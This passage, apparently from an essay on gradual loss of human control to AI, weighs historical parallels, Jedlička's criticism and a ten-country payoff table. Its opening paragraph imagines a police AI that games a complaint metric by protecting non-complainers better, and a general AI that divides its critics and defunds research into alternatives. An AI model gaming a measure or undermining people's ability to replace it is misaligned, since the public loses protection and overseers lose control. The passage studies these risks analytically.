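The first three mechanisms mostly explain delay, while dependency and opposition could make it permanent. Opposition can occur without a plan to take over. Clarke imagines a police AI that must minimize complaints by the end of each day and gives better protection to people who don't complain. A more general AI might divide its critics or cut funding for research into alternatives.

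Clarke finds historical precedents for each mechanism. Early farming arguably made the average life worse, through epidemics and hard labor, but farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbors. After some generations the farmers could not have returned to hunting and gathering, because there were too many people to feed and they had lost some of the skills.

His closest parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and tribes without guns risked being destroyed by tribes that had them, so each tribe had good reason to trade. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. By 1872 the British had substantial control over the country's future.

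These cases show that a series of sensible choices can end in a permanent loss. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because Clarke chose them to illustrate his mechanisms. He calls them far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the mechanisms did not lead to a permanent loss. The British also had their own aims from the start, so New Zealand may be a better parallel for the influence-seeking systems of Part II than for police software that optimizes a bad measure.

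Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would slide into such a trap passively. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. They may even react before the danger arrives, as bank customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden reversals, which could also be very disruptive.

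This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends current trends. The charge that these scenarios ignore opposition is less fair, since Christiano expects populist reform movements and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to coordinate. The disagreement is over whether resistance would succeed. People do push back, as they did after the Hugging Face attack, when California's attorney general filed a lawsuit. But that attack had an obvious victim and a company to sue, and a gradual loss of influence may have neither.

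### Why a single switch may not exist

The mayor in Christiano's example could switch off the police software. Reported crime would rise at once, partly because victims would start to complain again, and voters would probably blame her. Actual crime might rise too if her officers no longer knew how to plan patrols themselves. The systems that courts, insurers and neighboring cities use would keep running.

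Suppose ten countries use such systems. Each country gains 5 from its own use, but that use also makes every country, including itself, lose 1 through reduced influence over the future.

| Countries that keep using AI | Result for each country that uses it | Result for each country that stops |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | −5 | – |
| Nine | −4 | −9 |
| None | – | 0 |

All ten countries would be better off if they stopped together, but a country that stops alone goes from −5 to −9. Its off switch works, but the country has good reason not to press it even if its leaders fully understand the problem. This differs from an overseer's lack of evidence, and better measurement alone would not solve it.

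*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no defining event. The paper therefore places much of the risk management outside the AI systems, in decisions about how society adopts them and how people's needs are met.

Shared evidence could still make a joint decision easier. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how much influence people have lost, which wages and growth do not show. Clarke suggests describing the early warning signs in advance and setting up institutions likely to respond to them. Governments could then agree on what would justify action before they have to argue about whether it has happened.
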